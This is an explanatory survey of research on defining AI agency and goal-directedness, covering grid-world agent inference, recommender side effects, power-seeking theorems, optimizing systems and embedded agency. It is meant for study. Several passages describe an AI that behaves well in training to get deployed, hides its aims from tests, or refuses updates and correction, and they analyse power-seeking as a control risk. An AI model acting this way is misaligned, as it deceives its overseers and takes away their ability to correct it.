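Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, where a triangle could move up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and to whatever was in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and so 4²⁴ tables of responses, or more than a hundred trillion. There were only four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon, all with equal weight. The scores below measure how badly each family predicted a path. Lower is better, and a score 2.3 lower means that the family gave the path ten times the probability.

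| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing to another balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

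The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. It was still classified as an agent's because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that a device would rarely have got there. The result for the path that changed direction depended on the extra assumption that agents occasionally switch goals. Without it, the agent score was 92.1 and the device description was clearly favoured.

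So the method gives a definite answer, but only relative to the hypotheses on the two lists. The wall-following triangle could never have counted as an agent that wants to avoid walls, since that goal wasn't on the list. Random movement fits both families badly, but the calculation still divides all the probability between them. The answer also depends on the weights. If the observer penalizes devices for the computing time they use but doesn't penalize agents for planning, nearly everything looks like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing complicated goals twice as heavily.

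Mistakes cause a deeper difficulty, because a triangle that wanders might be pursuing the blue balloon badly or pursuing something else well. The grid-world model assumes that mistakes are random, but people and machines also make systematic ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring simple explanations cannot settle such cases. Researchers have since proposed other measures of goal-directedness, but this early one shows that simplicity can rule out silly goals without always identifying the right one.

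### Wijk's account without the word "agent"

In *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* (2019), Hjalmar Wijk set aside the question of definition and tried to state the danger from advanced AI while "tabooing", or avoiding, the words "agent", "goal" and "optimization". "Prosaic" refers to AI that developers build with roughly today's methods, plenty of computing power and little understanding of intelligence.

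In Wijk's simplified account of training, the developer draws models at random from a large space of possible models until one passes a test. A prior makes some models likelier to be drawn than others. The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will meet, so the important question is what the model does in the rest.

In a benign failure, a model does something random or stupid that has little effect on the world, as when an image classifier is given an odd photograph. In a malign failure, it does something competent that nobody wanted. Wijk imagined developers who test robots in simulated garbage dumps and release the first one that clears all the garbage. At a real dump, the robot builds tiny garbage-eating machines that copy themselves and eventually consume the Earth. Building these machines is the only thing the robot can do. It has no general intelligence and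 no plan to consume the Earth, so a search for agents might well miss it.

In these terms, alignment aims to rule out malign failures while reducing benign ones. These aims conflict, because whatever makes a model work well in new situations may also let it do the wrong thing competently there. Drexler's services are one possible answer. A company could use many specialized models, each of which may fail harmlessly outside its own job.

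Wijk considered the hypothesis that if the prior favours simple models and the test covers a wide enough range of situations, most of the models that pass will contain a procedure for maximizing expected utility. He thought this would be good news, since one could then predict a model's behaviour in new situations from its goal. A commenter found this surprising, because an agent may have a reason to deceive its developers, and reading a goal out of a neural network looks about as hard as understanding the network in any other way. The commenter seems right about that. Wijk himself doubted the hypothesis, partly because real systems have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. He also noted that selecting against agent-like structure may make models stranger without making them any less widely competent.

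Wijk's approach lets researchers ask questions that evidence can answer, namely which models pass a given test and how they behave afterwards, instead of asking whether a system is an agent.

### A recommender described by its tables

A small invented example shows how far this approach can go. A website shows each user one item a day, either varied or sensational. Each user has broad or narrow interests, and the chance of a click depends on both the type of item and the user's interests.

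| | Varied item | Sensational item |
|---|---|---|
| Broad user | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Narrow user | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each sensational item also has a 0.3 chance of permanently turning a broad user narrow. All users start out broad, and nothing else makes them narrow. Policy A shows varied items to broad users and sensational items to narrow users. Policy B shows sensational items to everyone.

Under B, a user has a 0.7 chance of staying broad each day, so only about 3% of users (0.7¹⁰) are still broad after ten days. B has turned about 97% of its users narrow, while A has turned none. This comparison fully describes B's influence, relative to A or an empty website, without referring to anyone's goals.

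The clicks are just as easy to calculate. A earns 0.5 a day, or 5 clicks per user over ten days. B would earn 9 if all its users were narrow from the start, but it loses half a click on every day that a user is still broad:

9 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹) ≈ 7.4

Suppose the company gives each policy a separate group of users for ten days and keeps the one with more clicks. It will keep B. Neither policy plans anything, and B doesn't even distinguish between kinds of user. A looks more like a click maximizer from day to day, because it always shows the item with the best chance of a click right now. B is behind after the first and second days but leads from the third day onward because it has changed its users, so a two-day test would have kept A. A planner would need foresight to choose B, but here B is selected because the test is long enough. Competition between firms could select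 policies just as well as a deliberate test.

The tables are less helpful when something changes. Suppose users tire of sensational items, and the 0.9 falls to 0.3. A system that maximizes long-term clicks and knows about the change would switch to policy A, which now earns 5 clicks over ten days, compared with 3.3 for B. Before the change, such a system would have shown almost exactly the same items as B. The only difference is that on the last day it would have shown a varied item to anyone who was still broad, since there was no time left to profit from changing them. B's table doesn't predict a switch. That is correct if the system is just the table, in which case it will keep showing sensational items as clicks fall. But a company that has seen only the system's past choices, and not its code, can't tell whether the system is the table or a maximizer of long-term clicks.

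The company's procedure is goal-directed in a way that B is not. If the company repeats the ten-day test with new users, A wins and replaces B. The company learns very little from repeating the test with the old users, because nearly all of them are narrow by then and both policies show sensational items to narrow users.

### Hidden incentives in training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in simple simulations that real training can select for this kind of side effect. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. The change can be good, as when a collision alarm works well and so encounters fewer collisions. But a recommender that developers score on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

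The paper defines its terms without making any claim about what a system wants. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the invented recommender, the incentive to narrow users' interests is always present, but it is hidden when each item is chosen for its immediate chance of a click and revealed under the ten-day test.

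Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a learner that can detect the incentive will almost certainly follow it. In one, the learner predicts two numbers that each average zero, so the right answer is always zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next round. The learner is supposed to maximize only its points in the present round, so it should defect every time.

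Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many populations now failed, especially large ones with frequent replacement. The scoring rule hadn't changed, and each learner was still short-sighted. But cooperating in one round left a learner better off in the next, so learners that happened to cooperate scored well and the outer process copied them, just as the company kept policy B.

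Populations also failed when replacement happened after every round, so selection for foresight wasn't the whole explanation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the previous round, so cooperation goes together with high scores even though it lowers the score on the current round. To check this, Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, without a population and set it to ignore all future reward. In three of five runs it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, so ignoring future reward evidently doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

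Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the later benefits of its actions. In the invented recommender, A and B would trade user groups every day. A would then collect clicks from users whom B had narrowed, and would win the ten-day test by about 7.1 clicks to 6.2. About 83% of the users would be narrow by the end, so the method protects future users better than those in the test. In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary learning, although some small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to a fifth of the time.

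A simulated news recommender gave more mixed results. Seeing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping didn't help here.

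The researchers built the shifts into their simulation, so the experiment can't measure how much real recommenders change people. It does show that a developer can alter a system's influence on its users by altering the training procedure, without changing the stated objective. Someone who described the system only by its objective would have no reason to expect this.

Later work addressed which changes are acceptable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that choosing a recommender also means choosing its effects on people. They train a model of users on past interactions, use it to forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalize changes outside a range they treat as safe. One option is to base that range on how preferences would have changed without the system's interference.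 In simulations, the model predicted users' responses to new recommenders well. The same idea works in the invented example, where a penalty of 2.5 clicks for each user turned narrow is just enough for A to win the ten-day test.

Preventing all change would be a mistake, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that users often consent to a recommender changing their tastes. Someone may use a music service to learn to like jazz, for example. The paper therefore recommends learning how people want their preferences to change. The click tables don't record this, so they can show that 97% of users became narrow but not whether the users mind.

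### One behaviour, several possible motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) uses selection by behaviour to predict the motives of much more capable systems. It starts with the computations inside an AI that influence its actions. Those that lead to well-rewarded behaviour gain influence during training, and the model is meant to predict which ones will still have it when the AI is deployed. The paper uses motivations only to predict outputs from inputs, and does not claim that anything inside the AI is structured like a desire.

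Several very different motivations can do equally well in training. An AI might seek reward, or seek to keep its influence for its own sake. It might have a long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and behave well in training because it must be deployed to achieve that aim. Or it might have a collection of narrow habits that happen to score well on the tasks its developers chose. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out what an AI might come to want by reflecting, which could matter more than selection.

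This limits the remedies that worked on the recommender. A two-day test selects policy A because B can't adjust to the test's length. A system that knew about the test and wanted to change users could show varied items for two days, then start changing users once the company had chosen it. Predicting this requires knowing the system's goal, and its click record from the test would look the same as A's.

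A well-chosen experiment might separate such cases, though more observation of the same kind won't. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes one in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful in plain view. An AI that seeks reward will accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it, while one that wants to keep its influence will refuse and go on looking harmless. A refusal is hard to interpret, because an AI that doesn't want to do harm would refuse too.

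## Optimization without a boundary between agent and environment (2020 to 2022)

The methods described so far begin by separating a system from its surroundings, so that an observer can record its inputs and outputs. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed skipping that step. He treats part of the world as a single system and asks whether it keeps ending up in the same state.

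### The whole system and where it tends to go

Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set, called its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition doesn't require identifying a part that does the optimizing or deciding whether any part intends the result.

| System | Basin of attraction | Target set | Recovers from | Doesn't recover from |
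|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | The ball anywhere in the valley | The ball at a lowest point | A push, or a lift to another spot in the valley | Someone swapping the ball for a cube |
| Growing tree | Any living tree, from a seed upwards, in good soil | A tree at its full size | The loss of leaves, a branch or even the trunk | Someone digging up and burning the roots |
| House under construction | Healthy builders with materials and a blueprint | A house that matches the blueprint | Someone removing walls at night | The loss of the builders or the materials |
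| Program finding the square root of 2 | Any positive estimate | An estimate equal to the square root of 2 | Someone overwriting the estimate with another positive number | A negative estimate, or damage to the code |

In the house example, Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, beds, power, materials and a blueprint. The chamber can then be described as a box of matter that tends to end up containing a house. One could also describe the builders as agents, which would probably allow more detailed predictions.

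The tree is harder to divide into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes, because no part of it acts on the rest as the builders act on the bricks. It stands in a sealed cube of soil and air 100 metres on each side. Natural selection shaped the tree's ancestors but isn't at work inside the cube. The tree's DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the whole tree collects.

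Flint grades optimizing systems in three ways, two of which are robustness and duality. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it, but flipping a single bit in its memory might disable the robot. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. The first example divides well, into the robot and the ball, while the tree doesn't divide at all.

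A system is retargetable if a tiny change would produce an equally robust system with a different target. Reversing one sign in the robot's code could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. No such change would redirect a ball rolling by itself, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. Retargetability matters most for control because it lets people use one small edit to change where the whole system ends up.

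### Finding the edge of a basin

The square root of 2 shows a basin exactly. Newton's rule replaces an estimate x with the average of x and 2/x:

next estimate = ½ (x + 2/x)

If x is too large an estimate of the square root of 2, then 2/x is too small, so their average is a better estimate. Starting from 1, the estimates run 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 3, the next values are 1.833, 1.462 and 1.415, and one step later the answer is again correct to four decimal places. Most software is much less robust to such changes. For example, changing a variable while a web server is using it will usually produce a wrong answer or a crash.

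For Newton's rule, the basin is the positive numbers. The average of a positive x and 2/x is never below the square root of 2, and from any estimate above it, each step removes more than half of the remaining error. A negative estimate stays negative, so the program converges just as reliably to the negative square root of 2, which is the wrong answer. From −1, for example, the values are −1.5, −1.4167 and −1.4142. The rule fails at zero because it would have to divide by zero.

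Flint's own program instead measures the slope of (x² − 2)² at the current estimate and takes a small step downhill. His essay treats every number that the computer can store as part of the basin, but the actual basin is smaller. Negative estimates near zero lead to the negative root, and an estimate of zero never moves because the slope there is zero. With his step size of 0.001, an estimate of 23 overshoots to about −25, then to about 40, and keeps moving farther away. The mistake doesn't undermine his definition, and it is an advantage that one can check a claim about a basin and find it wrong. But the example also shows that a system can recover from every small disturbance that anyone tries and still have a basin whose boundary nobody has found.

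### Systems that fail the test

Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Flint is right that a satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. He contradicts this elsewhere by using a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop within its target set.

Two more cases come from Daniel Filan, who had used them to challenge earlier definitions. The first is a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, which is a fairly unlikely arrangement of molecules. The bottle doesn't count as an optimizing system because the basin and the target set are the same, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. The second is whether the liver of someone working to make money is itself optimizing for money, since the work would stop without it. Flint answers that the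 person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. He thinks there is often no answer to which part is doing the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

This resolves the liver example, but people who want to control an AI system still need to know which part to change. Policy B from the invented recommender shows everyone sensational items. In the system made up of the website and its users, any starting mix of users ends up almost entirely narrow. If someone replaces half of an entirely narrow audience with new, broad users, fewer than 2% of the audience will be broad ten days later.

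The website and its users are therefore an optimizing system whose target is a narrow audience, even though nothing in B's table refers to anyone's interests. Policy A and its users are more like the satellite, since A doesn't change anyone's interests. Flint's description captures this difference in influence without mentioning a goal. It doesn't show whether the best remedy is to edit the table, find less suggestible users or change the ten-day test that selected B. To find that out, someone has to change one part at a time and see whether the audience still narrows.

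### Objections to the definition

A later review posted with the essay pointed out that mathematicians already call such a target set an attractor. It also said that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin will reach the target anyway. This is logically correct, but in practice the condition makes an observer work out which disturbances would push the system out of the basin.

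Flint had placed optimizing systems between Drexler's AI services and goal-directed agents. A network that recognizes faces is a service but not an optimizing system, while a robot that moves a ball to a chosen spot is an agent. Flint's example of something in between was a tree, and the reviewer asked for an example that was an AI system. The reviewer's main complaint, however, was about learning. In the reviewer's view, agency is optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore learning, "optimization risk" will include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies.

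Policy B with its users fills the gap but is hardly powerful. The reviewer expected systems powerful enough to be dangerous to become agents even if nobody designed them to. The drug-discovery loop is harder to classify because it learns to work around a supplier's closure, so it might count as an agent by the reviewer's standard.

Other objections are that the observer has to choose the target set, the disturbances and even the variables. One commenter imagined adding any number of dummy variables that a system resets to zero at every step. The basin then grows without limit while the target set stays the same size, so a trivial system looks like a powerful optimizer. The choice of disturbances can be just as misleading. In the Game of Life, an empty grid "recovers" when someone switches on a single cell, because a lone cell always dies.

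It is also unclear what makes a target set small. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* considers measuring a set's size by its probability, but the better a system is at reaching its target, the more probable the target becomes, and so the larger it is by this measure. One could instead use the probability the target would have had without the system, but that requires choosing a baseline, as any claim about influence does.

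Sealed systems raise a similar problem. A commenter objected that disorder in a sealed system never decreases, so the whole system can't end up in a smaller set of states than it started in. Flint's essay suggests assuming an outside source of power or considering only a limited period, and another commenter added that the system also needs somewhere to release disorder. In the sealed chamber, the bricks become more orderly while the builders' body heat disorders the air. The target set is small only if one counts the arrangements of bricks and ignores those of air molecules.

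Some goals, such as traveling as fast as possible, have no target set. Several commenters suggested replacing the target set with a score that the system tends to raise. Flint worried that one can always invent a score that a given system raises, the same problem that Shah's construction posed for utility functions. He became more open to the idea later in the discussion, provided that someone could measure how tightly a score constrains the system's behavior.

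Another commenter described a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by algebra, in a single pass, with no running estimate to disturb. Flint replied that such programs are rare, and that even the quadratic formula requires a square root, which the computer finds by repeated improvement. The commenter answered that those repeated steps optimize only the square root, not the original problem. This objection seems right, and it matters because a one-pass solver could be a component of a very capable system.

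*Defining optimization*, a description of the research problem, says that an optimizing system still has no accepted formal definition. Flint's definition works best where everyone agrees on which variables to track. For example, once we choose to track the estimate in Newton's method, we can calculate its basin of attraction.

### Keeping options open without being optimal

A concept related to Flint's retargetability is central to a theorem about instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in decision problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Shah, who had earlier argued that instrumental convergence needs a premise about goals, was a co-author. Real systems aren't optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022)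 showed that the result doesn't require optimality.

Suppose a player in a video game can bring about one of four outcomes. Set A contains only immediate death, and set B contains the other three outcomes, all of which require the player to survive. The player assigns a different value to each outcome and picks its favourite. There are 24 ways to distribute four values among four outcomes. Death comes first in 6 of them and an outcome in B comes first in the other 18, so a player with randomly shuffled preferences has a three in four chance of ending up in B.

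This can be shown without listing all 24 orderings. For any ordering that ranks death first, swapping the value of death with the value of each outcome in B in turn gives three new orderings under which the player survives. A different starting ordering never gives any of the same three. So at least three orderings lead to B for every one that leads to A.

The argument requires the player's choice to change when the values are swapped, but it doesn't require the player to choose well. For example, a player that gets its favourite outcome 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random still favours B in 18 of the 24 orderings. So does a player that always picks its least favourite outcome. A player that picks completely at random favours B under every ordering. A player that always picks death is an exception, because changing its preferences doesn't change its choice.

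In the general version, θ stands for the adjustable settings of a decision procedure, such as its preferences or the reward function used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli consider all the versions of θ that one can get by shuffling it, which they call its orbit. They assume that for each orbit there are n ways of shuffling that meet three conditions whenever someone applies them to a setting that favours A:

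- each produces a setting that favours B;
- the new setting is still among those under consideration;
- two different shuffles never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

It follows that, in every orbit,

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A).

In the four-outcome game n is 3, and 18 is exactly 3 × 6.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot make it leave. If an algorithm can explore a few more rooms but stays in the first because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two rewards will make it go to the sword instead. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can probably explore far more of the temple and is even more retargetable.

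Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to grow stronger as training methods improve, since people can apply a good general method to many different tasks. This is awkward for control because people want a system they can redirect with a small change, and by this argument such a system will keep its options open under most of the directions they could give it.

In the same game, the player's choice also depends on what it has preferences about. It has five possible first moves (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose that every move except "down" is fatal. If the player values the moves themselves, most shuffles of its preferences lead it to choose one of the other four. If it values later outcomes, most of which it can reach only by surviving, most shuffles lead it to go down. Both results follow from the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli regard preferences over moves as less worrying,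 but also as less useful to anyone who wants a task done.

### Why the count doesn't describe a trained network

The theorem is based on the number of settings, without weighting them by how likely each one is. Suppose that, nine times in ten, developers give the player one of the six orderings that put death first. The player will then survive only one time in ten, and the theorem will still be true. If the developers never consider any other orderings, the second condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

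Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this kind of objection to the 2021 paper, and most of it also applies to the later one. An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values have no effect on what it does. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could do many more bad things to her than good ones, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one.

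Thorstad also proposes replacing the single state of being shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which a system counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix. One could reply that a sensible system would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, however many there are, but this would also undermine the original argument, which depended on shutdown being only one state. In the four-outcome game, dividing death into five slightly different deaths, each with its own value, cuts the share of shuffles that lead to B from three in four to three in eight.

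This is a strong objection to inferring behaviour from the count alone. Thorstad's positive case, that a highly capable system would probably learn decent values, needs separate evidence. He reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. That shows how a chatbot answers questions, but it is only weak evidence of how a much more powerful system would act. Thorstad makes a stronger point about "power", which in these papers means being in a good position to achieve one's goals. Someone who wants to save the whales also seeks power in this sense, and that is very different from disempowering humanity.

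Turner and Tadepalli also note that reward adjusts a network during training, and that the network needn't end up pursuing it. Applying the theorem to a trained network therefore requires assuming that different rewards would give it correspondingly different goals, which they offer as speculation. They don't see how to apply the result to partially observable problems with infinitely many states, a serious limitation for a theory of systems acting in the real world.

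Turner later became much more critical of this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he says the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. In a footnote, he describes both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

The essay's main example comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a small sample of the possible sums. Almost all functions that fit the sample perfectly get most of the other sums wrong. Based on the number of functions alone, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but real networks learn to add because training strongly favours some functions over others. A better argument would use an estimate of how many settings of a network's internal numbers produce each kind of behaviour, which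 Turner considers much harder to work out.

Turner still worries that people will use scaffolds to turn models into agents and then give them large projects. When a commenter asked about training a powerful model for a very long time on the results it achieves in many environments, he agreed that this might well produce agency with a broad scope.

The theorem is easier to use where goals actually vary, as when a company lets thousands of customers give one planner their own tasks. The company can sample those tasks and count how many would go better if the planner ran for longer or had access to more accounts, instead of imagining shuffled preferences. If most would, a competent planner will tend to seek both, even though hardly any customers asked for either.

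## The case against relying on the agent model alone (2021 to 2026)

Flint introduced optimizing systems to avoid dividing the world into agent and environment. In April 2021 he published two essays, a day apart, on why someone should want to avoid that division. The shorter one, *beware over use of the agent model*, starts from the observation that some parts of the world have far more influence over the future than others. Someone could predict much of what will happen on Earth by watching eight billion lumps of matter, the ones we call people. Flint takes this to be a fact about the world, and the agent model to be only one way of describing those lumps. People who never use another description can't tell which features belong to the lumps and which to the description. He advises switching between descriptions from time to time, even if the alternative is less powerful.

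In a comment on the essay, Flint compared the mistake to modelling a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that one forgets real refrigerators are different. With AI, the mistake can also be self-fulfilling, because engineers who believe that people are fundamentally unchanging algorithms will expect any intelligent machine to be one too, and will build it that way.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* gives an example of how the word “agent” can mislead. The field of reinforcement learning adopted the word for reasons unrelated to planning. Yet if asked whether reinforcement learning or training on web text is more likely to produce a network that plans internally, many people would choose reinforcement learning because it “trains agents”. Reinforcement learning may well produce more planners, but the use of the word “agent” is not evidence that it does.

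### The fixed-policy assumption

In *Pitfalls of the agent model*, Flint (2021) noted that the agent model keeps the policy fixed while the environment changes over time. He thought this feature came from the description rather than from the system described. He counts even a robot that drives forward until it hits a wall, and then stops, as fitting the model, so he objects to the fixed policy, not to goals. His objection applies equally to a policy-level description such as the vacuum's four-line table.

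The assumption is nearly true for a robot vacuum because it runs the same program every day. For other cases, the model could let some actions rewrite the policy, but Flint says the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply if every part of the policy can change. He doesn't derive this, but a small invented calculation shows the difficulty.

Suppose a vacuum earns one point a day for cleaning, and each day's points count for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Carrying on forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Its owner offers an update that will make it keep away from the cat, which from tomorrow will halve its daily earnings. The standard calculation is:

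value of an action = today's reward + 0.9 × value of following the present policy from tomorrow

Accepting the update is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 points, because the vacuum will follow the new policy tomorrow, and that policy is worth only 5. Using the present policy's value of 10 instead wrongly gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as refusing.

We could repair this by treating the installed program as part of the state of the world. That works as long as something outside the program still chooses the actions. If the state includes the whole policy, it already determines what the vacuum will do next, which leaves no separate policy to optimize.

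Inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what someone values from what they do, has a related problem, because its conclusions depend on how often values are assumed to change. For example, a person might drink tea for twenty mornings and then coffee for ten. If their tastes are fixed, they seem to prefer tea slightly. If their tastes can change once, they have probably switched to coffee. If their tastes can change every morning, thirty separate preferences fit the record perfectly but give no basis for predicting what they will drink tomorrow. Flint suggests that the method might still work if values could change only at a limited rate. Orseau and colleagues had already tried something similar with grid-world agents that occasionally switched goals.

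Part of this criticism has a good reply. A policy can take account of everything the system has observed, so a vacuum that learns the layout of a flat may be following one unchanging rule. Learning of this kind doesn't violate the assumption. The assumption fails when something changes the rule itself, as when an engineer edits the code, a chip overheats, or the system overwrites its own memory.

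### Handing over, correcting and other pitfalls

Flint lists twelve pitfalls. Some concern how people see themselves, such as when someone puts off a tax return because they assume they will be just as willing to do it later. Four of the others matter most for AI.

He calls one of them the "agency hand-off fallacy". Anyone who pictures an AI as an unchanging algorithm will expect a single moment when people switch it on and permanently hand over influence. They then seem to have to choose between solving a long list of philosophical and technical problems beforehand and deploying a machine that may do things they would never approve. Flint thinks other designs could avoid this choice. He is right that AI does not inherently require a single handover, but one could still happen if a system became able to block further changes. The last chance to correct it would then be much like the moment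 he describes.

A second pitfall is to put most of the engineering effort into the decision algorithm and neglect the sensors, motors and computer, which may need just as much care. The vacuum's four-line program was correct, but someone had swapped the motor wires. In an assistant built on a language model, the neglected parts might be its tools and access permissions.

An AI that infers human values and then serves them may also make this assumption and treat those values as permanent. In the breakfast example, such an AI would keep making tea. Flint gives children, and adults going through major life changes, as examples of where this approach would fail.

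The last of the four is about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that models itself as a fixed algorithm can't represent an engineer's intention to change that algorithm, so it may find the engineer's behaviour incomprehensible. This could happen, but the vacuum example suggests that an AI that understood the change would be less corrigible. A vacuum that ignores how an update will affect its policy is indifferent to the update, while one that understands the effect, and still judges the future by its old scoring, has a reason to refuse.

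*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) contains theorems along these lines. An agent that ignores how self-modification affects its later behaviour assigns the same value to modifying itself and to not doing so, so it may do either at any step. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, gives itself one that assigns everything the maximum score. So dropping the fixed-policy assumption doesn't by itself make a machine easier to correct, because the criterion the machine uses to judge the change matters at least as much.

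Shah's summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* used the handover to show how the fixed-policy assumption misleads designers, and Flint accepted it. Another reader, Gordon Seidoh Worley, noticed that procrastination and self-hatred, two of the pitfalls of seeing oneself as an agent, leave people with less agency in the everyday sense. He wondered whether the agent model might end up as one optional lens among many. Flint agreed that it was a great lens to use when it helps, and that it was good to be able to set it aside. This position is easier to accept than his essay's more ambitious call for a "post-agent model".

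### Repairing the agent or replacing it

That call was partly a response to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which inspired Flint's critique but keeps the concept of an agent. The paper describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is too small to hold a full model of her surroundings, and is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself or break down.

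Most theory describes an agent that is separate from its environment. That theory can fail badly for an agent that is part of its environment, as a simple problem shows. A program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it can reason about its own code. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and calculating what to expect from taking the $10 means dividing zero by zero.

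A program that relies on logical proofs can do even worse. Suppose it takes the $5 whenever it can prove the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it found such a proof, it would take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. Löb's theorem implies that a sentence can be proved whenever one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

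Flint suggests a way around such puzzles while discussing a different case, in which an AI doesn't know how many copies of it exist. Designers tend to imagine themselves in the machine's place, but they could simply pick the design whose results they prefer. This makes the money problem trivial, since a program that always takes the $10 does better. The advice is good when designers can foresee the situation. But people want very capable machines largely for situations nobody has foreseen, where the machine has to compare its options itself and Demski and Garrabrant's problem returns.

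"Embedded Agency" also treats correction as an open problem about delegation. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor has all the power at first, because it chooses what to build, but the successor can outwit it. The successor may also have an incentive to resist changes, even if it understands them perfectly. The embedded agency account seems to describe this danger better than Flint's pitfall does.

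Flint's essays don't supply the post-agent model, but they point to research on how thinking depends on the body and to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's work on "intelligence without representation". A reader of the first essay called it "right and underappreciated" but struggled to say what anyone should do about it. Another reader suggested combining optimizing systems with Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which let an observer divide agent from environment without treating the division as fundamental. Flint strongly sensed a real question there but couldn't yet put it into words.

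### Systems that go on changing

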